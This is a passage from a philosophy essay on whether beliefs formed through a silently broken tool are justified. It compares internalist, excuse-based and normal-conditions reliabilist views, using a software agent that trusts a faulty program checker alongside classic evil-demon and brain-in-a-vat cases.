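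The same is true of the broken checker until the agent's evidence includes some sign of the fault. A long unbroken run of passes would be such a sign, so the 98% figure holds only for the first few programs after the fault. Real agents will rarely have such exact figures, but Weiner's account requires only rough judgements, such as that the evidence makes a claim very likely.

### Why only the reasoner's mind should count

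In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee argue for a broader thesis, mentalism, which implies that agents who are exactly alike mentally are justified in the same beliefs to the same degree. For a software agent, the counterpart of mental states is presumably the information it has received and stored.

Feldman and Conee argue from pairs of cases. Bob and Ray are in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both have read in yesterday's newspaper that today will be very warm. When Bob goes outside and feels the heat, his belief that it is very warm becomes better justified than Ray's. The heat was there all along, but it improved Bob's justification only once he felt it. Feldman and Conee generalize from five examples that justification changes only when something in the mind changes. They admit that this isn't a proof. The Bob and Ray case also doesn't favour their view over reliabilism, because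 feeling the heat is a more reliable way to tell the temperature than reading yesterday's forecast.

Feldman and Conee's discussion of forgotten sources bears more directly on the checker. In an example of Goldman's, Sally believes broccoli is healthy because she read it in the *National Inquirer*, an unreliable source, but she has forgotten where she read it. Goldman says her belief isn't justified. Feldman and Conee add that she also believes peas are healthy, which she read in the *New York Times*, and that she has forgotten that source too. She reasonably thinks she nearly always gets such beliefs from trustworthy sources. They argue that it would be completely unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other. They conclude that both are justified, but that the broccoli belief isn't knowledge because it is only accidentally true.

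An agent that used two checkers, one of which had silently broken, would be in much the same position. It would have no reason to drop only the conclusions that came from the broken one. Internalists can therefore agree that the fault deprives the agent of knowledge without saying that it also deprives the agent of justification.

Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, defends mentalism about propositional justification with another case of an unreliable source that the believer trusts. Claire, who collects ancient artefacts, vividly remembers her sellers as honest and reliable. But many of them are con artists, and her supposedly Viking Age ring is a replica. Egeland considers her belief about the ring no less justified than it would be if the sellers were honest.

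Littlejohn objects to this kind of view, and Egeland illustrates the objection with Blaire, a mental duplicate of Claire whose sellers really are honest. Blaire knows that her seller is trustworthy, so that is part of her evidence, but it can't be part of Claire's because it is false in her case. Blaire therefore seems to have better evidence than Claire. Littlejohn says that to avoid this result, internalists must deny that we know anything about the external world, allow that evidence can be false, or deny that knowing something is enough to make it evidence. Egeland allows false evidence. In *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, Kelly (2025) explores how the demon case challenges rival accounts of evidence, especially Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what they know.

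This dispute matters much less in the checker case. If the copy with the working checker does have the extra evidence that its checker works, that evidence only raises the probability that the program is correct from 97.8% to 97.9%. Both copies know about the record and the pass, so both have strong evidence even if only knowledge is evidence. Anyone who thinks the other copy's belief is unjustified needs a reason other than lack of evidence.

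Wedgwood tries to explain why rationality should depend only on internal states. He argues that facts about what it is rational for someone to believe must be able to guide their thinking directly, without further reasoning. He says that the immediate explanation of why someone forms a belief is always some state of their mind. A fault in the checker can't guide the agent's thinking directly, because it can affect the agent's beliefs only through the results the agent reads.

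He must also show that this state isn't knowledge, since one copy may have knowledge that the other lacks. He argues that a good explanation leaves out details that make no difference. If a door opens for anyone who draws a triangle on its keypad, and someone draws an equilateral triangle with three-inch sides, the door opens because she drew a triangle. The lengths of the sides aren't part of the explanation. Likewise, the agent accepts the program because it believes its checker works. Whether it also knows this makes no difference to what it concludes next.

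An externalist can accept this account of how beliefs form and still deny that justification has to guide anyone directly. Wedgwood points out that people can follow the advice to add salt when the water boils, though only once they have learned that it is boiling. "Rely on checkers that work" could be good advice of the same kind. Wedgwood's conclusion is about rationality, and he accepts that other evaluations, such as "correct", depend on external facts. An externalist may say that "justified" does too.

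### The connection with truth

The most serious objection to all these versions is that they connect justification too loosely with truth. BonJour, though an internalist himself, demanded a real connection, because it is hard to see why anyone should want justified beliefs if they are no more likely than others to be true. Engel built such a connection into his notion of doxastic justification. Feldman and Conee, however, accept that in a world where evidence is mostly misleading, well-founded beliefs would mostly be false. Alston, whom Weiner quotes, held that believing something on inadequate grounds is "not a good move in the truth-seeking game", even if the believer is justified in trusting those grounds. Just after the checker breaks, about three in ten of the programs the agent accepts are faulty, yet it is about 98% confident in each.

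Internalists answer that evidential support is itself the connection. Feldman and Conee hold that fitting one's beliefs to one's evidence is the best way to use that evidence in trying to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. Lehrer and Cohen thought reliability was too strong a connection and looked for one in the believer's own convictions about what is probable. Egeland's later thesis, *Internalism and the Nature of Justification* (Egeland Harouny 2020), describes the justification that knowledge requires as what favours the truth of the thing believed. In this sense, the agent's evidence favours the program being correct, even if the program is faulty.

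This reply is easier to accept for the agent than for Vicki, the woman in the vat. The agent's record consists of real successes, and most agents with such a record presumably do have working checkers. Vicki's record contains almost no real successes, so internalists can say that her evidence makes her beliefs probable only in a sense of "probable" that doesn't depend on how often beliefs like hers are true in her world. Weiner accepts this. He holds that we have to work out a priori how likely a claim is on given evidence, and he leaves particular cases to further argument. Someone who doubts that this can be done for Vicki could still accept the internalist's verdict about the checker.

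### Weiner on why justification matters

Weiner distinguishes a reliable procedure from one that the believer would be justified in thinking reliable. Someone reads six o'clock on a watch that stopped fifteen minutes ago without her knowing. Her procedure is unreliable, but given her information the watch is probably working, so she is justified in believing that it is six.

Alston's objection implies that it is better to believe what reliable procedures support, since those beliefs are more likely to be true. Weiner replies that by the same standard it would be better still to believe whatever is true, and then reliability wouldn't matter either. So there must be a standard besides success, and Weiner finds it by thinking about advice.

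Suppose Alice wants to bowl a strike. "Knock down all the pins" is certain to work if she does it, but she can't do it at will. She can aim at the right side of the head pin whenever she likes, but this often won't get her a strike. "Hit the right side of the head pin" is somewhere in between. None of these is the best advice in every respect, because the advice more likely to produce a strike is harder to follow.

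The agent could likewise try to accept only correct programs, only programs that a working checker has passed, or only programs that its evidence makes likely to be correct. It can apply the last standard using only the information it has. The first two are better at avoiding faulty programs, but the agent would have to guess when it was meeting them. Weiner argues that likelihood on the believer's information is the most effective guide to truth among the standards that depend only on that information. This is a good reason to care about evidential justification, but it doesn't show that reliability matters less, and Weiner doesn't claim that it does.

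### Reviewing beliefs formed while the tool was broken

Suppose the agent discovers the fault after its checker has passed ten programs in a row. On the figures above, the ten passes would have made the agent only slightly more suspicious of its checker, so just before the discovery it would still have been about 97% confident in each program. Internalists and externalists will agree about what the agent should believe now, because the discovery is new evidence. It should lower its confidence in each program to 70% and expect about three of the ten to be faulty, whereas before it thought that probably none were.

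It does matter when they decide what else to change. On Weiner's account, the discovery shows that the agent was one of the unlucky ones with that information, but it doesn't change what was likely given that information. A second agent with the same record might have accepted the same ten programs because it liked their names. The two agents would have had the same success rate during the fault, but only the first agent's beliefs would have been well-founded. A new checker will fix the first agent's problem, but the second agent would go on accepting about 30 faulty programs in every 100 even with a perfect checker.

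The reviewers may also want the agent to trust its next checker less, but one failure gives them little reason for that. The agent's evidence already implied a silent failure about once every 1,000 nights, or roughly every three years. Three silent failures in a month would be a good reason to raise that estimate, but the beliefs the agent formed before the first failure would still have fitted the evidence it had then.

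## The view that the belief is unjustified and the reasoner only excused

Littlejohn and Williamson agree with internalists that the agent with the broken checker reasoned well. They think this excuses the agent for believing that the program is correct, but that the belief is still unjustified. You justify something you did by arguing that there was good enough reason to do it, and excuse it by admitting that there wasn't but arguing that nobody should blame you.

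Suppose two people drive at 60 miles an hour where the limit is 55. One knows her speed and is taking a dying passenger to hospital. The other has a faulty speedometer that shows 55. The first driver may be justified, because she has a good reason to speed. The second has no such reason and would slow down if he knew his speed, so he has only an excuse.

The difference affects how other people should treat the two drivers. Someone who knew all the facts might clear the road for the first but would tell the second to slow down. Littlejohn makes a similar point about self-defence in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*. Bystanders may have a duty to help someone fight off a real attacker, but also a duty to stop someone who is using mace on an innocent person by mistake. An engineer who knew about the fault in the checker would likewise stop the agent from accepting programs, however carefully it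 was reasoning.

Littlejohn also separates excuses from exemptions, as the philosopher P. F. Strawson did. Madison, in *On Justifications and Excuses*, gives the example of an infant who kills someone by releasing a car's parking brake. The infant is exempt from blame because infants aren't responsible for anything they do. The driver with the faulty speedometer is generally responsible for how he drives, so he needs an excuse.

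### Williamson's three norms

Williamson (2014), in *Justifications, Excuses, and Sceptical Scenarios*, explains excuses with a general theory of norms, where a norm is anything that implies that someone ought to do something. From any norm N, he derives two more:

1. Comply with N.
2. Be the kind of person who is disposed to comply with N.
3. Do what a person disposed to comply with N would do in the circumstances.

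Madison illustrates these with a law against jaywalking. If attackers drag a law-abiding person across the street, that person breaks the law but still has the right disposition. If an anarchist paints a fake crosswalk that looks exactly like a real one, someone who uses it breaks the law but does what a law-abiding person would do. Both people are excused but not justified.

For belief, Williamson takes N to be the norm that one should believe something only if one knows it. In an example from *Finding Excuses for J=K* (2022), a museum has replaced some Victorian jewellery with a perfect copy because of a tip-off about a robbery. Mary sees the copy and believes it is Victorian. Mark visits a few days later, when the original is back, and forms the same belief in the same way. Only Mark knows that the jewellery he sees is Victorian, so on Williamson's view only his belief is justified.

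The agent with the broken checker is in Mary's position. It breaks the norm of believing only what it knows, but it complies with both norms that Williamson derives from that norm. The table compares the agent with three others.

| Agent | Knows the program is correct? | Disposed to believe only what it knows? | Believes what an agent so disposed would believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a working checker and a correct program | Yes, if a pass can give knowledge | Yes | Yes |
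| Careful, with the broken checker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usually careless, but follows the broken checker carefully this time | No | No | Yes |
| Accepts programs because it likes their names | No | No | No |

Williamson argues that believing what a well-disposed person would believe isn't enough for justification. In his example, Connie is disposed to avoid contradictions, but a device scrambles her working memory, and she comes to believe that 179 both is and isn't prime. Because Connie has the right disposition, whatever she believes is trivially what a person with that disposition would believe in her situation, yet hardly anyone would call her belief justified.

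Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that Williamson has stated the third norm too loosely. The norm should require a believer to exercise a disposition to comply with N, and the device prevents Connie from exercising hers, much as packing material prevents a fragile glass from breaking. The agent does exercise its good disposition, because nothing has interfered with its own reasoning. It therefore meets even Dykstra's stricter norm, and Connie's case gives us no reason to think its belief is unjustified. Williamson has to rely on his claim that knowledge is the norm of belief to conclude that the agent's belief is unjustified.

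The knowledge norm is very strict. Even when the checker works, 15 of every 701 programs it passes are faulty, and under this norm the agent's beliefs about those 15 are unjustified, although it formed them exactly as it formed the others. Madison attributes a weaker norm to Littlejohn's earlier work, that one should believe only what is true. After the fault, 700 of the agent's 1,000 beliefs meet that weaker norm, because 700 of the programs happen to be correct. Only the knowledge norm implies that all 1,000 are unjustified.

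A similar choice arises in legal theory. *Justification as Excuse Plus* (Edwards, 2025) considers the view that someone is justified in an act only if there is an undefeated reason for it and they would have had an excuse if they had lacked that reason. The agent meets both conditions for the 700 correct programs if the reason for accepting a program is that it is correct, but for no program if the reason has to be that a working checker passed it.

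The agent might avoid breaking Williamson's norm by believing something weaker. On its evidence, the program is still about 98% likely to be correct. The agent may well know that, so it could believe "on my evidence, this program is very probably correct" without breaking any of the three norms. It goes wrong only if it also believes outright that the program is correct.

### Why good reasoning may be a sign of an excuse

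Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath discuss a man who drinks petrol because he has every reason to think it is gin. They imagine him protesting that drinking it was perfectly rational, and conclude that he is offering a justification. Littlejohn replies that we would reject his excuse if drinking the petrol had *not* been reasonable. Likewise, the driver with the faulty speedometer has an excuse only if he looked at it and had no reason to distrust it. We should therefore expect people with good excuses to have acted reasonably too, so reasonable conduct can't show that someone is justified.

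Littlejohn goes further, claiming that people whose rational capacities are intact deserve an excuse only if they used those capacities excellently. This seems too strong, since we often excuse a tired colleague for forgetting a minor task without thinking they did anything excellent. But his reply to Fantl and McGrath needs only the weaker claim that some excuses depend on good reasoning.

He also argues against equating "rational" with "justified". Suppose the agent must accept every correct program and reject every faulty one, and that its checker has broken in the opposite way and now fails everything. The checker fails a correct program, and the agent rationally concludes that it must reject the program. If whatever is rational is justified, the agent is justified in rejecting it. But nobody can be justified in doing what they must not do, and the rule requires the agent to accept this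 program.

One way out is to deny that a genuine norm can depend on anything a person could be rationally mistaken about. Littlejohn thinks this would rule out nearly every norm, because people can have strong but misleading evidence even about their own minds. Evidentialists have the same problem. An agent might use a silently broken calculator to work out how strongly its evidence supports a claim. It could then believe something its evidence doesn't support, despite reasoning as carefully as anyone could ask.

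An evidentialist could reply that the calculator's answer is evidence too, so the belief fits the agent's total evidence. Littlejohn discusses a similar view of moral norms, on which strong evidence that a norm exists is enough to make it exist. He objects that, on this view, Huckleberry Finn would have been obliged to hand over Jim, the runaway slave, if all of Huck's evidence had indicated that he must. The evidentialist need not accept this view of moral norms, since evidence about what one's evidence supports could matter for belief without creating moral duties.

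Littlejohn's argument shows that someone can reason admirably and still break a norm, whatever the norms are. So we can't tell whether an agent's belief is justified from how admirable its reasoning is. But the argument doesn't show that the norm of belief is knowledge, or even that the norm is external.

He argues for that by appealing to the connection between belief and action. He holds that whether someone is justified in believing that they ought to do something depends on whether doing it would be right. If the agent believes that it ought to release a program, and releasing a faulty program would be wrong, then its belief is unjustified whenever the program is faulty. According to Littlejohn, Cohen accepts that what we ought to do can depend on facts we don't know but denies that what we ought to believe can depend on them. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the 300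 faulty programs, so it supports a truth norm better than a knowledge norm.

### Weak justification and good dispositions

The weak justification that Goldman proposed in 1988 gives reliabilists a similar option. He contrasted it with strong justification, which requires a reliable process. An unreliably formed belief is weakly justified only if the believer doesn't think the process is unreliable and has no reliable way of finding out. He had in mind people in a culture that relies on astrology and oracles, who know of no better methods and can't be blamed for using these.

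If the checker counts as part of the process, the agent's belief is not strongly justified. It may not even be weakly justified, because the agent could have discovered the fault by submitting two programs it knew to be faulty. That depends on what it means to "have" a way of finding out. If being able to run this test is enough, Vicki's beliefs in the vat are weakly justified and the agent's belief is not, although the agent is deceived about far less.

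The comparison with astrology strengthens BonJour's complaint that weak justification gives deceived people too little credit. Vicki responds to her experiences exactly as Norma does in the park, yet on Goldman's account Vicki's beliefs have the same status as an oracle's prediction.

The reliabilists Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor deny that deceived people's beliefs are justified but grant that the beliefs are rational. Cohen objects, in a passage that Littlejohn quotes, that a rational belief is simply one with a rational justification, so anyone who calls a belief rational but unjustified must have some other kind of justification in mind, and he asks what it is. Littlejohn answers that a belief is rational if the believer responded well to the reasons there appeared to be, and justified if it complies with the norms of belief. A reliabilist could answer that the other kind of justification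 is reliability.

In *Ambiguous Rationality* (2017), Williamson also distinguishes two ways a belief can be rational. The evidence may support it, or someone generally disposed to follow their evidence would hold it in the circumstances. Neither implies the other. For example, a person's evidence might support a difficult theorem that even someone with that disposition would fail to work out. The agent's belief seems rational in both ways, so Williamson can give the agent considerable credit without calling its belief justified.

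Maria Lasonen-Aarnio explains this credit in terms of dispositions. On her view, a reasonable belief manifests a disposition that is good because of how it works across a range of cases, and a good disposition can still misfire when conditions are unfriendly. To decide whether a disposition is good, we compare it with others the thinker could have had. In an example Dykstra takes from her work, lifeguards can't pay attention only when someone is about to drown, because they can't tell when that is until it is too late. The best disposition they can have is therefore to pay attention all the time.

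Ideally, the agent would trust its checker only when the checker works, but it can't do this without some way of detecting faults. Relying on a checker with an excellent record may be the best it can do between tests, but it could test the checker more often. Dykstra makes the same point about a shopper who mistakes a plastic plant for a real one in the "real plants" aisle of a garden centre. The shopper could have looked more closely, so we can call her belief reasonable only if we say that a quick look was good enough.

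Lasonen-Aarnio's approach also applies to the reverse case, in which the checker is working but a trustworthy colleague mistakenly tells the agent that it has broken. If the agent ignores the colleague and keeps accepting programs, Lasonen-Aarnio would allow that the agent might still know they are correct. But the agent would be unreasonable, because an agent disposed to ignore such reports would also ignore the true ones.

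### Is an excuse enough credit?

Robert Audi compares someone who believes a vivid hallucination to a skilled surgeon who does everything possible and still loses the patient. The surgeon should feel regret but not guilt, and has nothing to apologize for. Audi concludes that the hallucinating person's belief is justified. Littlejohn replies that we would also expect regret without guilt from someone with a good excuse.

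The comparison is hard to apply to the checker because Audi's surgeon doesn't seem to have broken any rule. Operating may have been the right decision even though the patient died. But suppose a hospital requires surgeons to use sterile instruments, and its sterilizer has silently broken. A surgeon who trusts it breaks the rule but has an excellent excuse. The checker is like Audi's surgeon if the norm of belief is to follow the evidence, and like the second surgeon if the norm is knowledge.

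Madison compares three people who believe the same thing. One sees that it is true, one has recently become a brain in a vat and only seems to see it, and one believes it because of brainwashing. All three are blameless, but the first two seem better justified than the third. So the person in the vat must have more in their favor than blamelessness. Cameron Boult raises the related worry that an excuse isn't enough for a careful reasoner, who did something well.

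Littlejohn can explain the difference between the deceived person and the brainwashed one without saying that the deceived person's belief is justified. Brainwashing damages a person's rational capacities, so it gives them an exemption. The deceived person's capacities are intact, and their excuse depends on having used them well. Littlejohn's *A justification for excuses* gives a similar reply to Jessica Brown, a critic of the view that only knowledge is justified, saying that an excuse requires exactly what is good about a reasonable false belief.

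Madison recognizes that his comparison only refutes the view that deceived people are *merely* blameless, so he also argues that they don't need an excuse. People need an excuse only when they have done something wrong, and he thinks Williamson moves too quickly from saying that false beliefs are defective to saying that they break a norm. If a driver runs over an invisible child, the result is terrible, but Madison doesn't think the driver acted wrongly. A false belief could likewise be bad without breaking a norm.

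Madison suggests identifying the norms of belief by looking at which beliefs we properly criticize. He sees nothing to criticize in the beliefs of the demon's victims, whereas we would criticize the victims if they doubted that they had hands. He concludes that their beliefs comply with the norm, whatever it turns out to be. One candidate is that you should believe what seems true to you if you have no defeater.

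His comparison with doubt reveals a gap in Williamson's account. An agent that never believed anything would never break the norm of believing only what it knows, but it would be useless for deciding which programs to accept. If an agent with a long record of success and no sign of trouble refused to believe its checker, we would want to criticize it, and the knowledge norm alone doesn't explain why.

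But Madison's test can't settle whether the agent's actual belief complies with the norm. Williamson and Littlejohn can criticize that belief for resting on a worthless pass while agreeing that the agent isn't to blame. The test also depends on people being able to tell breaking a rule with a good excuse from not breaking it, and there is experimental evidence that they often can't.

### Experiments on blameless rule-breaking

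In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw ran seven online experiments about people who break a rule through no fault of their own. In one story, Doreen drives home after a mechanic has secretly tampered with her speedometer. It shows 55 miles an hour, which is the speed limit, but she is doing 60. In others, a baker in a "natural" baking contest uses artificial sweetener from a package labelled "natural sugar", and a chess player takes too long over a move because a rival has altered his copy of the rules.

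Of the 153 participants in the first experiment, all of whom had correctly answered questions about the facts, such as how fast Doreen was driving and what the limit was, 92% said that the person in their story should not be criticized. But only half agreed that there was any sense in which the person had acted incorrectly, and 45% agreed in Doreen's case. In the second experiment, Turri and Blouw asked 150 other people whether the person had broken the rules, and 56% said yes. Those who said no were about as confident as those who said yes.

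Turri and Blouw suggest that saying someone broke a rule can sound like blaming them, so people deny it to be fair. They call this "excuse validation". When they let 58 people choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91% chose the first. They also told 71 people about a ship's technician who sends the wrong signal because his copy of the rule manual contains a misprint, which is close to relying on a corrupted database. Only 45% said that he broke the rules, though 75% said that he unintentionally broke them. 29 of the 71 contradicted themselves by denying that he broke the rules but agreeing that he did so unintentionally. Answers did not differ significantly between a version where the mistake started a war and one where someone only had to update a database by hand.

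One result doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Turri and Blouw gave 95 people very short versions of the chess story, one of which said only that someone had tricked the player about the time limit. For every version, at least 95% said that the player broke the rules. A tricked player seems just as blameless when the story leaves out the details, so the details themselves must affect how people answer.

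Turri later repeated the basic experiment with 329 Koreans and Americans, in a study also titled *Excuse Validation* that included another driver with a tampered speedometer. Overall, 47% said the person broke the rule, 69% said they did so unintentionally, and 17% were willing to blame them. Koreans and Americans gave similar answers. Older people were more likely to deny that anyone had broken a rule, though Turri says this needs replication. He notes that a wish to avoid sounding critical doesn't easily explain why 31% denied even an unintentional breach. He suggests that some people may feel so strongly that rule-breakers deserve punishment that they can't admit a blameless person broke a rule.

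These results make Madison's method look risky. Nearly everyone thought that people like Doreen shouldn't be criticized, and about half wrongly concluded that such people had done nothing incorrect. Philosophers who find it obvious that the agent's belief is justified may be making the same mistake. Turri and Blouw cite evidence that professional philosophers are prone to other biases when they judge cases.

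However, the experiments don't show that the agent broke a norm. Participants knew the speed limit Doreen had to obey, but philosophers disagree about what the corresponding limit on belief is. Internalists think the norms of belief are more like the rule "keep your speedometer at or below 55", which Doreen would have followed. A better test of their intuition would be to ask people whether the agent's belief is unjustified through no fault of the agent's own. If most people said yes, as they did about unintentional rule-breaking, the internalists' intuition would look much more like excuse validation.

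## The view that reliability in normal circumstances is what counts

Vicki, the woman in the vat, forms beliefs by exactly the same process as Norma does in the park, where the process produces mostly true beliefs. Several reliabilists think this is enough to justify Vicki's beliefs. They agree that a justified belief has to come from a reliable process, but they measure reliability in a privileged set of circumstances, which the believer needn't be in. On their view, a process that is reliable in those circumstances produces justified beliefs anywhere.

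This view agrees with internalists that Vicki's beliefs are justified, and with Bach and Engel that a belief's justification depends on reliability.

A theory of this kind has to specify which circumstances count. It also has to explain why reliability in those circumstances should matter for someone who is not in them, and this has proved harder.

### Goldman's normal worlds

In 1979, Goldman considered an early version of this view, on which reliability is measured in environments that nobody has manipulated. That would exclude the demon's world. But Graham points out that people manipulate their environments constantly, and beliefs formed by lamplight are no worse because somebody switched on the lamp. Nobody would lose justification, either, if a benevolent God had arranged the world so that perception works.

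In 1986 Goldman proposed that a belief is justified only if the process that produced it is reliable in "normal worlds", which are possible worlds where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. One of those beliefs is that perception is a good guide to one's surroundings, so perception is reliable in every normal world. Vicki's beliefs can therefore be justified even though her world is far from normal.

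Goldman gave up this theory two years later. It was unclear which general beliefs counted, and very different worlds could fit whichever ones he chose. It was also unclear who "we" were, since the beliefs of all humans who ever lived would pick out different worlds from those of present-day philosophers. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz objected that the theory doesn't require our general beliefs to be reasonable, so normal worlds might turn out to contain witches. Graham adds that our general beliefs probably contradict each other, in which case they aren't all true in any world and there are no normal worlds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory also makes it trivial that our general beliefs are justified, when whether they are justified seems to be a serious question.

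The most influential objection is a counterexample that Goldman published himself and credited to Cohen. It describes a world with clairvoyance waves, which carry information as light and sound do here. The inhabitants use them to detect their surroundings accurately. Their clairvoyance would be unreliable in normal worlds, which have no such waves, so the theory implies that their beliefs are unjustified. Yet their beliefs seem as justified as those we form by sight. Goldman later tried measuring reliability in the actual world instead, which avoids the questions about whose beliefs determine which worlds are normal. But the actual world has no clairvoyance waves either, so the same case is a counterexample to this version too.

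### Sosa and Comesaña on reliability in the speaker's world

Sosa (1991), in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, makes justification relative to an environment. He defines an intellectual virtue as a competence that would mostly lead someone to the truth about a certain range of matters in certain conditions. An example is the ability to tell the colours and shapes of objects at arm's length in good light. The same competence can be a virtue in one environment but not another. Vicki's beliefs are therefore justified relative to our environment but not relative to hers.

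Sosa also gives a reason to prefer this to Goldman's weak justification, which requires only that the believer be blameless. Suppose demons choose a victim's beliefs by throwing dice, and by coincidence the beliefs are perfectly coherent. The victim believes he has a splitting headache but feels no pain, and believes he is looking at black coal when he seems to see a white snowball. He has no way of discovering that his beliefs are badly formed, so they are weakly justified. But something is clearly wrong with him that isn't wrong with Vicki. Unlike hers, his experiences don't lead to his beliefs in a way that would produce truth in a good environment.

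In later work Sosa distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is "apt-justified" if it comes from a virtue that is reliable in the believer's own world, and "adroit-justified" if it comes from a virtue that is reliable in our actual world. Vicki's beliefs are only adroit-justified, while those of the clairvoyant aliens are only apt-justified. The beliefs of a clairvoyant alien in a vat are neither apt-justified nor adroit-justified, because clairvoyance is unreliable both there and here. Graham objects that the alien in the vat should get the same verdict as Vicki.

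Since 2007 Sosa has used "apt" differently. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it comes from skill, and apt if it hits the target because of the skill. A belief is therefore apt if it is true because the believer is competent, so every apt belief is also adroit. Vicki's beliefs are adroit but not apt in either sense.

Like "here", the phrase "our actual world" depends on who is speaking, since it refers to the speaker's own world. Graham shows that this has odd results. The aliens speak truly when they call their clairvoyant beliefs justified, but we speak falsely when we say the same of those beliefs. We can truly say that Vicki's beliefs are justified, but she is wrong if she says so herself.

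Juan Comesaña tried to turn this feature into an advantage. On his *indexical reliabilism*, a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it is actually reliable. The word "here" has one sense even though it can refer to different places, and Comesaña argued that "justified" needs only one too. "Vicki's beliefs are justified" can express the true claim that perception is reliable in our world or the false claim that it is reliable in hers. He derived these two readings from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's framework for sentences whose content depends on the world in which someone utters them.

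Ball and Blome-Tillmann argue in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon* that the framework doesn't supply both readings. When we say "Vicki's beliefs come from an actually reliable process", the ordinary content (the "horizontal" proposition) is that the process is reliable in our world, which is true. The other possible content (the "diagonal" proposition) is true in any world where someone uttering the sentence would be saying something true. It is false in Vicki's world but true in ours. So what we say is true on both readings, and Comesaña needs one on which it is false.

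In *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* (2024), Ask Zaar concludes that the theory isn't tenable until someone finds a linguistic mechanism that keeps it from collapsing into a theory with two concepts of justification. Even if someone does, whether the aliens are justified will still depend on who is talking about them. That is hard to accept in a theory meant to connect justification to how well a process tracks the facts.

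### Burge on the conditions that formed the capacity

Tyler Burge holds that a believer's own perceptual system determines which circumstances are normal. In *Entitlement*, he argues that a perceptual belief has warrant only if the way it was formed is reliable in the conditions that gave the perception and the belief their contents. He uses "warrant" where others use "justification", and means by it the property that makes a belief a good route to truth and knowledge.

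This view relies on a theory of what perceptions are about. For example, a perceptual state represents roundness because creatures with that perceptual system interacted with round things in ways that help explain how they navigated the world. The conditions in which those interactions happened are the normal conditions for that state. Burge thinks Goldman's appeal to the actual world was close to right but not specific enough, because the actual world contains many different situations. Someone could spend more time in bad situations than good ones without automatically losing their warrant.

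The table compares three views on where a process has to be reliable, on the assumption that both vat victims' perceptual systems formed in ordinary surroundings.

| Believer | In the believer's own world | In our actual world | In the conditions that formed the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norma, seeing in the park | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Vicki, in the vat | Not justified | Justified | Justified |
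| An alien using clairvoyance at home | Justified | Not justified | Justified |
| The same alien in a vat | Not justified | Not justified | Justified |

Graham thinks all four believers are justified, and only the last column gives that result. Faria (2017) also finds a normal-conditions theory more plausible than indexical reliabilism.

On Burge's view, warrant depends on where the believer's perceptual system came from. People who are moved into a vat without knowing it keep their warrant. Burge thinks that even someone born in a vat can have warranted beliefs, if their perceptual system evolved in an ordinary environment or if the scientists copied its stimuli from one. He also allows that a perceptual system can take on new contents through long association with a new environment, so Vicki's normal conditions could eventually change.

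Some perceptions provide no warrant even in normal circumstances. Graham describes Burge's example of a rabbit that perceives danger far more often than there is any, because missing a predator harms it more than a false alarm does. Its perception of danger is useful but was never reliable, so it provides no warrant. An internalist might say that the rabbit, if it has beliefs, is as justified in believing there is danger as in believing there is grass.

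The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about human beliefs against "home world reliabilism", a closely related theory by Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer. If philosophers discovered that nothing is really coloured, beliefs about colour would be false everywhere, including in the conditions that formed our colour vision. The theory would then imply that nobody had ever been justified in believing that grass is green, though few people had any reason to doubt it.

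Burge's account also covers some reasoning. He thinks interaction with the environment shaped most of our ways of drawing conclusions from experience, and most of them fit the environment's patterns, though this fit is probably not part of their nature. He also thinks purely statistical evidence can provide warrant. For example, someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a random draw are red is warranted in believing that the first ball will be red, even if they don't know that it will be.

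### Whether reliabilism needed changing

In *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, Baysan (2017) argues that all these revisions are unnecessary, because the simplest form of reliabilism already implies that Vicki's beliefs can be justified. Reliability is a disposition, like fragility, and a thing can have a disposition that never shows. In an example from David Lewis, a sorcerer guards a fragile vase and casts a protective spell every time something hits it, so the vase never breaks but is still fragile. Lily is a truthful person whom a mind-controlling villain forces to lie whenever she speaks. Baysan thinks that she is still reliable, and that Vicki's perception is too, because the demon or the computer only prevents its reliability from showing.

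Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, argues that "reliable" here must describe what a process would do in some range of circumstances, since almost none of the beliefs Vicki's process has produced are true. A track record is a poor measure of reliability anyway, because someone could acquire a perfect ability to add and die before using it, and a student could guess every answer on a quiz correctly. But Madison then imagines a demon who deceives people like Vicki in every possible world where they exist. If their perception couldn't produce true beliefs anywhere, he says, it isn't disposed to produce them, just as a vase that God had made unbreakable would no longer be fragile.

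This argument doesn't apply to the ordinary case, in which someone could unplug the computer. Madison's better argument is that Baysan has reintroduced privileged circumstances. Baysan says that a reliable process mostly produces true beliefs "in the right circumstances", and these can't include a deceiving demon. A vase is fragile because of its internal structure, but the reliability of a way of forming beliefs also depends on its surroundings.

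Wishful thinking would produce true beliefs in a world where a kindly demon made people's wishes come true, so it too has a disposition to produce truth in some circumstances. To call perception reliable and wishful thinking unreliable, Baysan has to explain why the park is one of the right circumstances for perception but the demon's world isn't one for wishful thinking. Baysan's point about dispositions is correct, but reliabilists still have to answer the question that Goldman, Sosa and Burge were trying to answer, which is what makes circumstances the right ones.

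Madison also raises BonJour's question of why anyone should want justified beliefs if they are no more likely than others to be true. Baysan has no answer, because he allows that all of someone's justified beliefs could be false. The same question arises for every theory that gives special weight to circumstances the believer isn't in.

### The explanatory challenge

Graham thinks Burge's theory gives the right verdicts, but he wants to know why they are right. He has some Royal Bank of Scotland banknotes in his wallet. They would buy a coffee in Glasgow, but he is in New Jersey, where no café will take them. Their value in Glasgow doesn't make them worth anything in New Jersey. Graham asks why, then, perception's reliability in the park should give any standing to a belief formed in a vat.

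Some reliabilists, such as Lyons and Senor, deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham, following Sosa, calls this response "heroic". On this view, Vicki's beliefs would be justified if she were in normal conditions, but aren't justified where she is.

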